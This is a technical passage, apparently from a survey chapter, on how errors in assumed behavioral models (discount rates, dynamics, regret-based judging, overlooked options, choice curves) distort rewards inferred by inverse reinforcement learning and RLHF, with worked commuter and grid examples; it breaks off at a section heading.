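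| Direction of actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Right and up, or right and down | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Left and up, or left and down | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, trying to go right earns (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0, because the rewards for the diagonal moves cancel. Nobody can tell from behavior on slippery ground which reward the agent has. On firm ground, where diagonal moves never happen, the agent does best by going right under the first reward and left under the second.

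If the agent slips only 1% of the time, a similar pair of rewards still exists, but the second reward must assign 199 to each diagonal move to the right. Someone who can rule out such large values need not worry much about a mismatch this small.

### Using a learned reward somewhere else

The same ambiguity matters even when the behavioral model is correct. A designer may infer a reward in one environment and use it in another, or want a machine that is more patient than the person it learned from. In the longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee carries over to the new setting, even if the dynamics or the discount rate changes only slightly. For any policy the person follows, some pairs of rewards that explain it perfectly are at distance 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new setting. The proof applies to the same broad classes of models as the two misspecification theorems.

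A learner does much better if it stays in the same setting and keeps using its wrong assumption. Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational with a discount rate of 0.95, but the learner assumes 0.9 both when it infers R_H and when it plans. By construction, R_H at 0.9 predicts the policy the learner observed. The most frequent actions in that policy are the best ones at 0.95, so the learner finds the person's best plan. The error in planning cancels the error in inference. A mistake about the dynamics cancels in the same way if the learner plans with the dynamics it assumed.

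So the two theorems are less worrying for people who only want to imitate the demonstrator. They matter when someone uses the learned reward without the assumptions used to infer it, for example by correcting the discount rate after learning or by treating the reward as a description of what the demonstrator wants.

Observing the person in several environments reduces the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate credit this result to *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021). In the original commuter example, the connecting train is better than the direct one by 1.2 when the connection works 80% of the time. If the learner also observes the commuter during a period when it works 50% of the time, it infers that the connecting train is worse by 4.5. These two numbers imply that making the connection is worth 5 more than taking the direct train, and missing it is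 worth 14 less. The learner can then predict the commuter's choice for any other probability. This requires both the commuter and the learner to know the real probability in each period.

### Learning from a demonstrator in a different environment

Sometimes the learner and the demonstrator really do face different dynamics, as when an autonomous car learns from recordings of a car that handles differently. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study this case and obtain a much milder result. Their learner finds a policy that visits each state as often as the demonstrator did and is otherwise as random as possible, which is the maximum causal entropy approach. They compare the policy it learns from a demonstrator with different dynamics to the one it would learn from a demonstrator with the same dynamics. The difference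 in true return is at most

γ · |R|max · D / (1 − γ)²

Here |R|max is the largest absolute value of the true reward. D measures the mismatch between the two sets of next-state probabilities. It is the largest sum of absolute differences between them for any state and action. If the only difference is one percentage point in the chance of making a connection, D is 0.02.

The loss is therefore at most proportional to the mismatch. This is consistent with the dynamics theorem because Viano and colleagues bound the performance of one policy in the learner's environment, while a STARC distance covers every pair of policies. They also assume that the reward depends only on the state, which leaves much less room for redistribution. And their bound grows with the largest reward, so it is weak when rewards are large and nearly cancel, which is the only case where a small mismatch can do serious damage.

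The constant can also be large. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and D = 0.02, the bound is 1.8, while returns can range from −10 to 10, a span of 20. If γ is 0.99 instead, the bound is 198 and the span is 200.

A small example shows how the loss arises. One action leads to a good state with reward 1, the other leads to a bad state with reward −1, and the agent stays in whichever state it reaches. The demonstrator always picks the good action but slips into the bad state 10% of the time. The learner never slips, so to match the demonstrator's state visits it must deliberately choose the bad action 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, this lowers its return by 1.8, compared with a bound of 18. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight based on this example, but it only shows that a loss proportional to D is unavoidable, since the actual loss is 1 − γ times the bound.

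If the demonstrator never slips and the learner does, no policy can match the demonstrator's visits. Viano and colleagues give an algebraic condition for a match to exist, but it does not require action probabilities to lie between 0 and 1. In this reversed case, their equations have a solution, but it gives the good action a probability above 1.

Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that takes over with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. The learner must match the demonstrator's visits despite these interruptions. In the example with the slipping demonstrator, setting α to 0.9 makes the opponent responsible for all the accidents, so the learner always picks the good action and the loss disappears. But the robust method has a weaker general guarantee than the ordinary one, because it adds a term of 2(1 − α) to γD, so the support for the method comes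 from the example and from experiments.

Viano and colleagues tested the robust method on four grid environments and on a fifth where the reward depends on the distance to colored objects. They created the mismatch by sending the demonstrator to a random cell on up to 20% of moves and the learner on up to 10%. The ordinary method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed closer to a policy trained on the true reward. When the demonstrator's moves were reliable, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one because it guarded against accidents that rarely happened. A version for continuous movement also outperformed its ordinary counterpart.

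The main comparisons use the best-performing value of α, which a user would not know in advance. Viano and colleagues recommend setting 1 − α to about half the estimated mismatch. If the estimate is too low, the losses grow with the mismatch as before. If it is too high, the policy becomes slightly too cautious. Even with a good estimate, their guarantee covers only the learned policy's performance and does not bound how far the inferred reward is from the true one.

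## When reward error grows only in proportion to model error

Hong and colleagues do bound the error in the inferred reward itself. They regard their example of a small bias that ruins the inference as contrived, and their main theorem points the other way. Suppose the reward has parameters θ with true values θ*, and maximum-likelihood fitting gives the estimate θ̃. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, which comes with a constant c > 0,

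E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ D( π*(s) ‖ π̃(s; θ*) ) ]

The left side is the expected squared error in the parameters. On the right, π*(s) is what the person does in state s, and π̃(s; θ*) is what the model predicts they would do given their true reward. D measures the gap between the two, averaged over the states the person visits.

### Divergence and curvature

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(true probability/predicted probability) over the person's choices. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when the person often makes choices that are unlikely under the model. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that the commuter takes the connecting train on 76.9% of mornings. The entropy-maximizing commuter takes it on 74.6% of mornings, which gives a divergence of 0.0014, and the habitual commuter takes it on 38.4%, which gives 0.34.

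Strong log-concavity concerns how the predictions change with θ. For each state and action, the logarithm of the predicted probability must curve downward in θ, with a second derivative of −c or lower. (With several parameters, this must hold in every direction.)

Suppose again that the only unknown is the reward θ for the direct train. The model gives the connecting train a share of P = 1/(1 + exp(θ − 6.2)). The logarithms of both trains' shares have the same second derivative, −P(1 − P). If we know that θ is between 4.2 and 8.2, then P is between 12% and 88%, and c is about 0.105. Without any limits on θ, c would be zero, because commuters almost never take a terrible train and the data therefore contain little information about how terrible it is.

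Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will never make them switch to vanilla. More generally, as a single parameter increases, the probability of an action may rise and then fall, but it cannot fall and then rise.

They also give a navigation problem that violates the condition. In the center of a three-by-three grid, going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and it is optimal when θ is at most 4 or at least 6. Suppose there is one alternative, worth 6. With β = 1, the person goes up 98% of the time when θ is 0 or 10, and 27% of the time when θ is 5. A learner that sees someone go up 98% of the time cannot tell whether θ is 0 or 10, and an arbitrarily small error in its model can lead it to infer the wrong one.

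This can happen whenever people plan ahead. The value of an action is the value of the best plan that starts with it, and the best plan can change with θ, so the value can fall and rise again even if every reward is linear in θ.

### From curvature to the bound

With unlimited data, the proof takes only a few lines. Let ℓ(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a | s; θ) over the person's actual choices. The learner picks the θ̃ that minimizes ℓ. Since ℓ curves upward at a rate of at least c, it rises at least as fast as a parabola on either side of its minimum:

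ℓ(θ*) ≥ ℓ(θ̃) + (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖²

Rearranging gives

(c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ̃)

Now subtract the average of −log π*(a | s) from both ℓ(θ*) and ℓ(θ̃). Their difference stays the same, but each becomes an average divergence:

ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ̃) = E[ D(π* ‖ π̃(θ*)) ] − E[ D(π* ‖ π̃(θ̃)) ] ≤ E[ D(π* ‖ π̃(θ*)) ]

The last step holds because a divergence is never negative. Multiplying by 2/c gives the theorem.

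| Commuter | Divergence from the model | Error in θ | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-maximizing | 0.0014 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Direct train from habit on half of mornings | 0.34 | 1.67 | 2.53 |

The theorem is linear in that it bounds the *squared* reward error by a multiple of the divergence. When the gap between the person's choice probabilities and the predicted ones is small, the divergence grows with the square of that gap, so the reward error is roughly proportional to the gap. Here the gaps are 2 and 38 percentage points.

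Hong and colleagues give a longer proof that requires both the learner's model and the person's true behavior to be log-concave. The proof has a gap at the end, where it drops a term as if it were a divergence and therefore nonnegative. That term can be negative because the actions come from a person with parameter θ*, not θ̃. The shorter argument avoids this problem and requires log-concavity only of the learner's model. This matters for the habitual commuter, whose behavior is not log-concave. As the direct train gets worse, the commuter's share of trips on it levels off at one half, so the logarithm of that share curves upward. A learner can also check whether its own model is log-concave, but it cannot check how the person would behave with other rewards.

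### What the unique-reward assumption buys

Hong and colleagues assume that θ* fits the dataset better than any other parameter under the *true* model, which removes sampling error. Without it, a learner with the correct Boltzmann model would typically still misjudge the direct train by about 0.075 after 1,000 mornings, even though the divergence is zero. The theorem can hold exactly for a finite dataset only if such errors are absent.

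Strong log-concavity rules out ambiguity. If two different parameters predicted the same choices, every action would have a higher probability at the parameter halfway between them, which is impossible because probabilities sum to 1. The proof for unlimited data therefore needs no separate assumption that the reward is unique. But if two rewards do predict the same choices, strong log-concavity fails for every positive c, and the theorem does not apply.

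### False beliefs and myopia

Two corollaries bound the divergence for particular biases. Both assume that the person and the model choose according to the soft values of the maximum causal entropy model, with α = 1. In the first, the person is wrong about the dynamics, and Δ is the largest total difference between believed and assumed next-state probabilities for any state and action. The average divergence is then at most

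2|A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest absolute reward. In the second, the person discounts at γ* and the learner assumes γ̃. The average divergence is at most

2|A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) )

Multiplying either bound by 2/c gives a bound on the squared error in the reward parameters.

These bounds can be very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the person's is 0.9, the second bound is 40. No divergence in this setting can be much larger than that anyway, so the bound is uninformative.

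A much tighter bound holds for small biases. If no soft action value differs by more than x between the person and the model, the divergence is at most x²/2. Take the same rewards with γ = 0.9, and suppose the person is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point about the chance of making a connection, so Δ is 0.002. The first corollary limits the divergence to 0.8. But the soft values differ by at most γR_maxΔ/(1 − γ)², which is 0.18, so the divergence is at most about 0.016. Because this bound shrinks with the square of the bias, so does the bound on the squared reward error, and the reward error grows at most in proportion to the bias.

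### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether the theorem's prediction holds for ordinary biases. Their first environments were three grids of 8 by 4 squares with lava, a goal and a nearer waypoint. The waypoint gave a reward of 1 and the goal a reward of 3, which the learner had to infer. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. One simulated person underestimated this risk and headed for the goal past the lava. Another discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint. In both cases the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

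Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position, from 0 to 1, and each dataset contained 10,000 observations. One simulated pilot misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft. Another was still learning to fly, which they simulated by stopping its training early. The results followed the same pattern.

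Finally, Hong and colleagues collected flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Mixing this imitation policy with a near-optimal one produced a series of models that came steadily closer to the human policy. The inferred pad position became more accurate as the model improved.

This supports the theorem, but the test was easy. Each experiment inferred a single number within a known range. Mixing the true policy into the model also moves it directly toward that policy, while real improvements to a model may fix one bias and leave another. The experiments measured the size of the errors but did not directly check whether log-concavity held.

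### When assuming Boltzmann rationality is worse than not learning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, reached a less reassuring result with larger biases. They simulated biased people by changing one part at a time of the equation that defines optimal values. The biases included overestimating control over events, expecting good luck, planning only a few steps ahead, discounting hyperbolically and caring only about the best moment of an experience.

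The main tests used 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions. The reward had three unknown numbers with four possible values each, giving 64 possible rewards. The learner observed up to 30 steps and computed the exact probability of each reward. Chan and colleagues scored it by its average log loss, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. If all 64 rewards are equally likely at the start, a learner that ignores the data scores log 64, or about 4.2.

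A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes did worse than one that ignored the data. In a small gridworld, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a modest reward at the bottom because a bigger one at the top is beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner infers that the top reward cannot be much bigger, and more steps of the same kind would strengthen that inference.

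This is compatible with the linear bound, which allows large errors when the divergence is large. Log loss also has no upper limit when a model is confidently wrong, while the parameter error can't exceed the range of the parameters. Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model was often good enough. A learner that was given the type of bias but not its strength beat the Boltzmann learner in many cases. So did a learner that modeled a short planning horizon as steep discounting, or the reverse.

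When the learner knew the bias exactly, it could infer rewards more easily from some biased people than from rational ones. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing under all of them, so the learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would overtake or merge depending on how much they valued speed, which gave the learner half the information it needed.

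### People who are still learning

The novice pilot in Hong and colleagues' experiment has a fixed goal and is getting better at reaching it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that if we know only that such a person's average loss compared with the best action goes to zero, we can identify the best action but little else. Someone who takes the train every morning might love trains or be indifferent to them, and watching for more mornings won't tell us which.

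The observer can infer much more if the person is Boltzmann-rational at each step with respect to their current estimate of the reward, and the estimate approaches the truth. The observer counts how often the person takes each action, takes logarithms, divides by β and subtracts the mean. For a single repeated choice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the person's early mistakes add at most

(average error of the person's estimates so far) / (smallest share of any action)

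to the error in the inferred reward. If the person has misjudged each option by at most 0.1 on average, and no share is below 20%, this comes to 0.5. A separate term for sampling error shrinks with more observations. The early mistakes thus fade as the person learns, though slowly for any option that the person rarely takes.

### Why the good news and the bad news are both true

Skalse and Abate prove that almost any error in the discount rate or the dynamics can make the inferred reward badly wrong, while Hong and colleagues bound the reward error that these two kinds of model error can cause. The theorems do not conflict, because they differ in what the learner may infer, which model errors count as small, and how they measure reward error.

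Skalse and Abate usually let the reward be any function of the transition. Potential shaping then changes the reward without changing the model's predictions, so c is zero. In the choice between a direct route and a detour, a learner that assumes a discount rate of 0.9 instead of 0.95 makes a small error if the second leg's reward is the only unknown, but the error is unbounded if the first leg's reward is also unknown.

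The two papers also differ in which model errors they count as small. Skalse and Abate count this mismatch as small because 0.9 is close to 0.95. Hong and colleagues compare the behavior the model predicts with what the person does. For the original reward, the person takes the detour 53.5% of the time and the learner's model predicts 52%, a divergence of 0.0004. Shifting the reward between the legs with x = 100, as before, leaves the person's rate at 53.5% but raises the model's prediction to 99.4%, a divergence of 1.7. By this measure, the model is badly wrong about the people for whom the inference fails. The factor R_max in the corollaries has the same effect because it weakens the bounds when rewards are large.

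That explanation doesn't cover Skalse and Abate's result on continuous models, where the predicted behavior is close for every reward. The difference here comes from how reward error is measured. Reversing the preferences of the commuter who barely cares gives a STARC distance of 1 but a Euclidean distance of only 0.024, which Hong and colleagues would count as a tiny error.

Euclidean distance can also understate important errors. If the learner misplaces the landing pad by a tenth of the screen, the squared error is 0.01, but a craft aiming for the wrong spot may miss the pad. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may not change smoothly with its parameters.

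The right side of the linear bound depends only on the person's actual reward and the states they visit, whereas ε-robustness requires success for every possible reward. The bound can therefore be small for one person even though the same bias would mislead the learner about someone else.

Skalse and Abate criticize the Euclidean distance and the unique reward, and they also call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. This is fair, since Hong and colleagues offer an intuition and one counterexample but no general test. Still, the condition is easy to check in simple cases. It holds for a Boltzmann model of a single choice if the rewards are linear in θ, θ has a limited range, and every change in θ changes at least one prediction. For harder problems, a learner can compute the curvature of its own loss. Curvature near zero in some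 direction indicates that the data hardly constrain the reward in that direction.

Two papers from 2026 extend these positive results. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, apart from sampling error, a learned reward transfers to new settings about as well as the expert's own slightly wrong goal would. It assumes that the expert behaves exactly as the model predicts for some nearby reward. This is essentially Skalse and Abate's condition for a harmless error, so the guarantee applies to a case where the error is already mild. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses a strong-convexity argument, like the one above, for learners that can't observe the state directly and must estimate it with an imperfect model. With suitable settings, the imperfect model's contribution to the bound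 shrinks with the square root of the error in the estimated state.

### Could a learner infer the behavioral model too?

Inferring the behavioral model along with the reward avoids the risk of assuming a wrong model, but several combinations of the two can fit the same data. Suppose the learner suspects that the commuter sometimes boards the direct train out of habit, but doesn't know how often. The connecting train's share of 38.4% fits equally well with no habit and a reward of 6.67 for the direct train, habit on half of all mornings and a reward of 5, or habit on 60% of mornings and a reward of 3. Observing more mornings would give a more precise estimate of the share, but wouldn't show which combination is correct.

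Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is completely general. They call the behavioral model a planner. For any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward, for example one that produces the behavior whatever the reward is. If nothing is known about the planner, any policy a machine might adopt has, under some possible reward, a loss at least half as large as the largest possible loss.

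One would normally deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. No explanation can be much simpler than the behavior itself, because the planner and the reward together determine it. But three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
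- The person gets a reward for each action they take, simply for taking it, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for exactly those actions and always picks the worst one.

A sensible explanation describes someone's wants and biases separately, so it probably needs a longer program. Even among sensible explanations, we can't use simplicity to determine whether the person wants something and pursues it fairly well or wants the opposite and pursues it perversely, because the second program needs only two extra minus signs. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and one could design a language that favors the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that can't be learned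 from observation alone.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such assumptions. One learner was given the true reward in some tasks, which is enough to resolve the commuter's case. If we know the direct train is worth 5 on weekdays, we can work out the habit from the weekday choices and use it to infer the weekend reward. The other learner was given no rewards and relied on the assumption that the person was close to optimal. It first trained a neural network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the data.

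The tests used random 14-by-14 grids and 12 kinds of simulated people, half of them with random noise in their choices. Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much of the best possible true reward the plan collected:

| Learner | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learns the planner, knows some rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner, assumes near-optimality | 86.4% |
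| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumes optimality | 67.0% |

Without the initial training on optimal behavior, the second learner collected only 2.6%, which shows how much depended on the assumption of near-optimality.

All four learners used a neural network that plans only approximately, which hurt their performance. With an optimal demonstrator, the first learner collected 86.9%, while a version with an exact planner and the correct model collected 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this mainly for people without noise. The exact planner, which assumed optimality, collected 96% or more for four of the five noiseless biases, but only about 9% when the person was Boltzmann-rational and about 72% on average over all 12 kinds of people.

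Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid using a planner. They train a network to map behavior directly to reward, using examples where the reward is known. On Shah and colleagues' test, it came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person. It also worked in a simulated task where a robot arm must pick up an object and move it to a target, even though the demonstrations were only gestures that reached toward the target. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward, while standard imitation methods made no progress.

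Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behavior, weighted by their probability. The guarantee requires that people behave the same way during training and use, and that the training data cover the situations a later policy will reach. When the data did not cover those situations, some inferred rewards had false peaks that a policy could exploit.

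The known rewards in both studies came from simulators. Chan and colleagues point out that experimenters have no such source for real people, because people's reports of what they want may suffer from the same biases. Experimenters can assign a goal and pay people for reaching it, but the learner then has to assume that people have the same biases when they pursue their own goals.

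## Rewards learned from comparisons when the choice model is wrong

Developers who fine-tune language models usually learn a reward from people's judgments rather than their actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they ask labelers which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and fit a reward model to thousands of such answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to get a high reward while staying fairly close to its starting point. The Bradley-Terry formula is a model of how people choose, and like any behavioral model, it can be wrong.

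### What a correct fit recovers

Under Bradley-Terry with β = 1, if a labeler prefers one response to another with probability P, the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the difference between the two rewards. With enough comparisons, the learner therefore recovers the reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt. It cannot recover a constant added to every reward, but such a constant does not affect the policy ordering, as in the one-state choice between train, bus and bicycle, so the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards is zero.

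For finite data and rewards between 0 and 1, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the sum of the squared errors in the gaps over n comparisons. With probability 1 − δ, this sum is at most a constant times log(N/δ), where N is the number of candidate reward functions, so the bound on the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The paper puts the constant at 2e, but its argument gives 4e² once the proof is corrected to divide by the square of the curve's slope.

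In longer tasks, labelers compare segments of behavior, usually of equal length. When the lengths are equal, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no comparison, but it can change the best plan. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If each step instead has a reward of 1, the best plan is to never reach the goal. Skalse and colleagues' result that comparisons determine every reward therefore depends on comparing segments of different lengths.

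### People who judge by regret

The usual formula assumes that labelers add up the rewards in each segment. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge the decisions instead. In one example, a car speeds toward a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

Their alternative scores a segment by its regret, which is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps. V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, so each term measures how much worse the chosen action is than the best one. The probability of preferring a segment is a logistic function of the difference in regret.

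Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who had first learned the rules of a delivery game. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, depending on the road. The regret model fit best, with an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, but it still left much of people's behavior unexplained. With large training sets, both models led to near-optimal policies in this game.

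Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that if labelers judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the learner infers the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and treats it as a reward. For the original commuter, the advantage is −1.2 for the direct train, 0 for the connecting train, 0 for the next train and −10 for the bus.

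| Plan | True return | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting train, then next train | 6.2 | 0 |
| Direct train | 5 | −1.2 |
| Connecting train, then bus | 4.4 | −1.8 |

Each return is exactly 6.2 too low, so the ranking is correct. Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake always preserves the optimal policies. The earlier results on STARC imply that it also preserves the whole policy ordering and that the distance is zero, because the optimal advantage is the true reward after S′-redistribution and potential shaping with Φ = V*.

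As before, the guarantee holds only in the original environment. If the connection starts to work only half the time, the learned reward is still 1.2 higher for the connecting train, because the advantage was calculated from the old odds. This error would not have occurred if people had judged by summed reward.

The guarantee also depends on the constant that comparisons between journeys of equal length do not determine. If the learner adds −10 to every journey leg but gives the office a reward of 0, the direct train is worth −11.2 and the best plan from the table is worth −11.8. The learner then recommends the direct train only because it never involves a second leg.

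Knox and colleagues studied this problem in 90 small grid worlds. They compared planning with the learned numbers as rewards against taking the action with the highest number in each state. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. When some loop had a positive total, the planning agent circled forever, and when every loop had a negative total, it headed for an exit. This explained which method did better in 73 of those 75 runs.

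One remedy is to include segments that continue after the task has ended, where every further step earns 0. This fixes the constant, and in experiments it moved the highest learned number in each state closer to 0. It did not fully remove the problem, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias toward or against ending the task is still common. Choosing the action with the highest learned number in each state avoids the bias, but is shortsighted if labelers actually judged by summed reward. For imperfect fits, the evidence is experimental, and there is no bound on the distance between the learned and true rewards.

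The two models agree when two segments start in the same state, chance plays no role and both segments end the task, as with a single answer to a single prompt. In a longer conversation, developers usually train the model to maximize the score of its next response and ignore later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, which already accounts for later turns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the standard fine-tuning method follows from either model. Reading the score as an advantage makes the method consistent, but it does not establish that labelers think about later turns.

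### Options the person never considered

A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she did not notice a cheaper, larger one. If a learner wrongly assumes she saw both, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses this example to introduce a learner's errors about which options a person chose from.

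Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. Each person gave the best route from the set they considered, but the learner interpreted it as a choice from a different set. They measured the loss in return relative to a learner that knew the person's real options, so a negative loss means the mistake happened to help.

| The learner's assumed options | Did the person consider the best route? | Average loss |
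|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's options and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change the learner's plan. The first two rows are symmetric because, if the person would make the same choice from either set, the loss from mistaking set 1 for set 2 equals the gain from the opposite mistake. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if both mistakes are equally likely. In practice, one mistake is probably more common than the other, because a designer who lists every feasible option will tend to include ones that people overlook.

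The largest loss, 24.7, occurred in the last row, where the person's choice can be the worst of the options the learner considers. The person picks the better of two bad routes, but the learner compares that route only with shorter ones that have less lava, so it infers that the person prefers lava and longer routes.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options to make such cases rarer. This helps only if the person knows about the best option. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner assumed the person also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The learner's assumed set was too large, and the loss was 0.67.

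A single overlooked option can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose a commuter would get a reward of 3 from cycling and 0 from the train or the bus, but doesn't know about the bicycles for hire and takes the train and the bus equally often. A Boltzmann learner that assumes the commuter also considered cycling infers that cycling is worse than both, and the STARC distance from the truth is 1. So the number of overlooked options alone cannot bound the error.

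This problem should be smaller for comparisons, because the learner knows which two responses the labeler was shown. A labeler might still skim a long response and miss what makes it good. Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations and left other kinds of feedback to future work.

### The wrong curve

The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve to turn reward gaps into choice probabilities, but people's choices may follow a different curve. This mismatch often does little harm. Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and labelers' choices follow the cumulative normal curve. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the fitted rewards are about 5.6, 1.7 and 0, which are at a STARC distance of 0.017 from the true rewards.

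If every pair is compared equally often, any increasing choice curve preserves the ranking of the responses. The fit matches each response's predicted number of wins to its actual number. A better response wins more often against every opponent, so it gets a higher score.

Uneven comparisons can produce a wrong ranking. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 10, 2, 1 and 0, and a labeler picks the better one nine times in ten, however large the difference in reward. The dataset compares A with D, B with C, and C with D. Each comparison implies a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, so the learner infers 2.2 for A, 4.4 for B, 2.2 for C and 0 for D. It ranks B above A, although A's true reward is 8 higher. The model fits the data perfectly, but the inferred reward's distance from the true reward is 0.64, which is worse than inferring that the labeler is indifferent.

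*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this result for choices that are close to even. The fitted rewards are those whose gaps come closest to the labelers' log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. The paper also gives an example where labelers' limited attention reverses the learned ranking. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a similar fit but weights every pair equally. In the example, this fit would put all four responses in the right order and reduce the distance to 0.25, but the learner would need data on all six pairs.

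Direct comparisons of A with B would also have revealed the problem. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. For this labeler they add up to 2.2. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, average the square of this sum over random triples of responses and call the result the triangle-curl. They prove that it is zero exactly when some reward function explains the choices through Bradley-Terry. When the triangle-curl is positive, it limits how well any reward model can predict the choices, however large the neural network.

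These bounds concern prediction rather than distance from the true reward. For example, if a model's average log loss is L above the minimum, its accuracy at predicting the preferred response is at most √(2L) below the best possible. An excess loss of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. Even a triangle-curl of zero doesn't imply that the inferred reward is right, because labelers who consistently overrate long answers can follow Bradley-Terry perfectly for the wrong reward.

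Two other recent guarantees also do not bound how far the inferred reward is from a fixed true reward. *Mind the Gap* (2026) covers learners whose Bradley-Terry assumption is wrong, but its guarantee includes an extra term for the mismatch. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) measures a policy by how often people prefer its responses when Bradley-Terry fails.

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) lets the curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities be any increasing function and learns it together with the policy. He looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed divergence from the starting model. The scale of the reward does not matter because that limit determines how far the policy can move.

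The other proportions can be recovered because reward gaps add up. The gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the responses are varied enough, the only way to stretch the gaps and preserve these sums is to multiply them all by the same number. Kallus proves that the difference between the learned policy and the best one is at most a constant times the error in the learned scores, after the most favorable rescaling and shift for each prompt. The theorem does not give a value for the constant, and it assumes that the same curve applies to every comparison and that the model can represent the best policy.

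The method cannot recover the proportions for a labeler who is right nine times in ten regardless of the gap, because those choices reveal only which response is better. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) starts from this limitation. It describes recovering the true reward as difficult, if not impossible, when the curve is unknown, and uses only the direction of each preference. Kallus's result is more favorable because it assumes richer data and does not need the scale.

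### Near-certain choices

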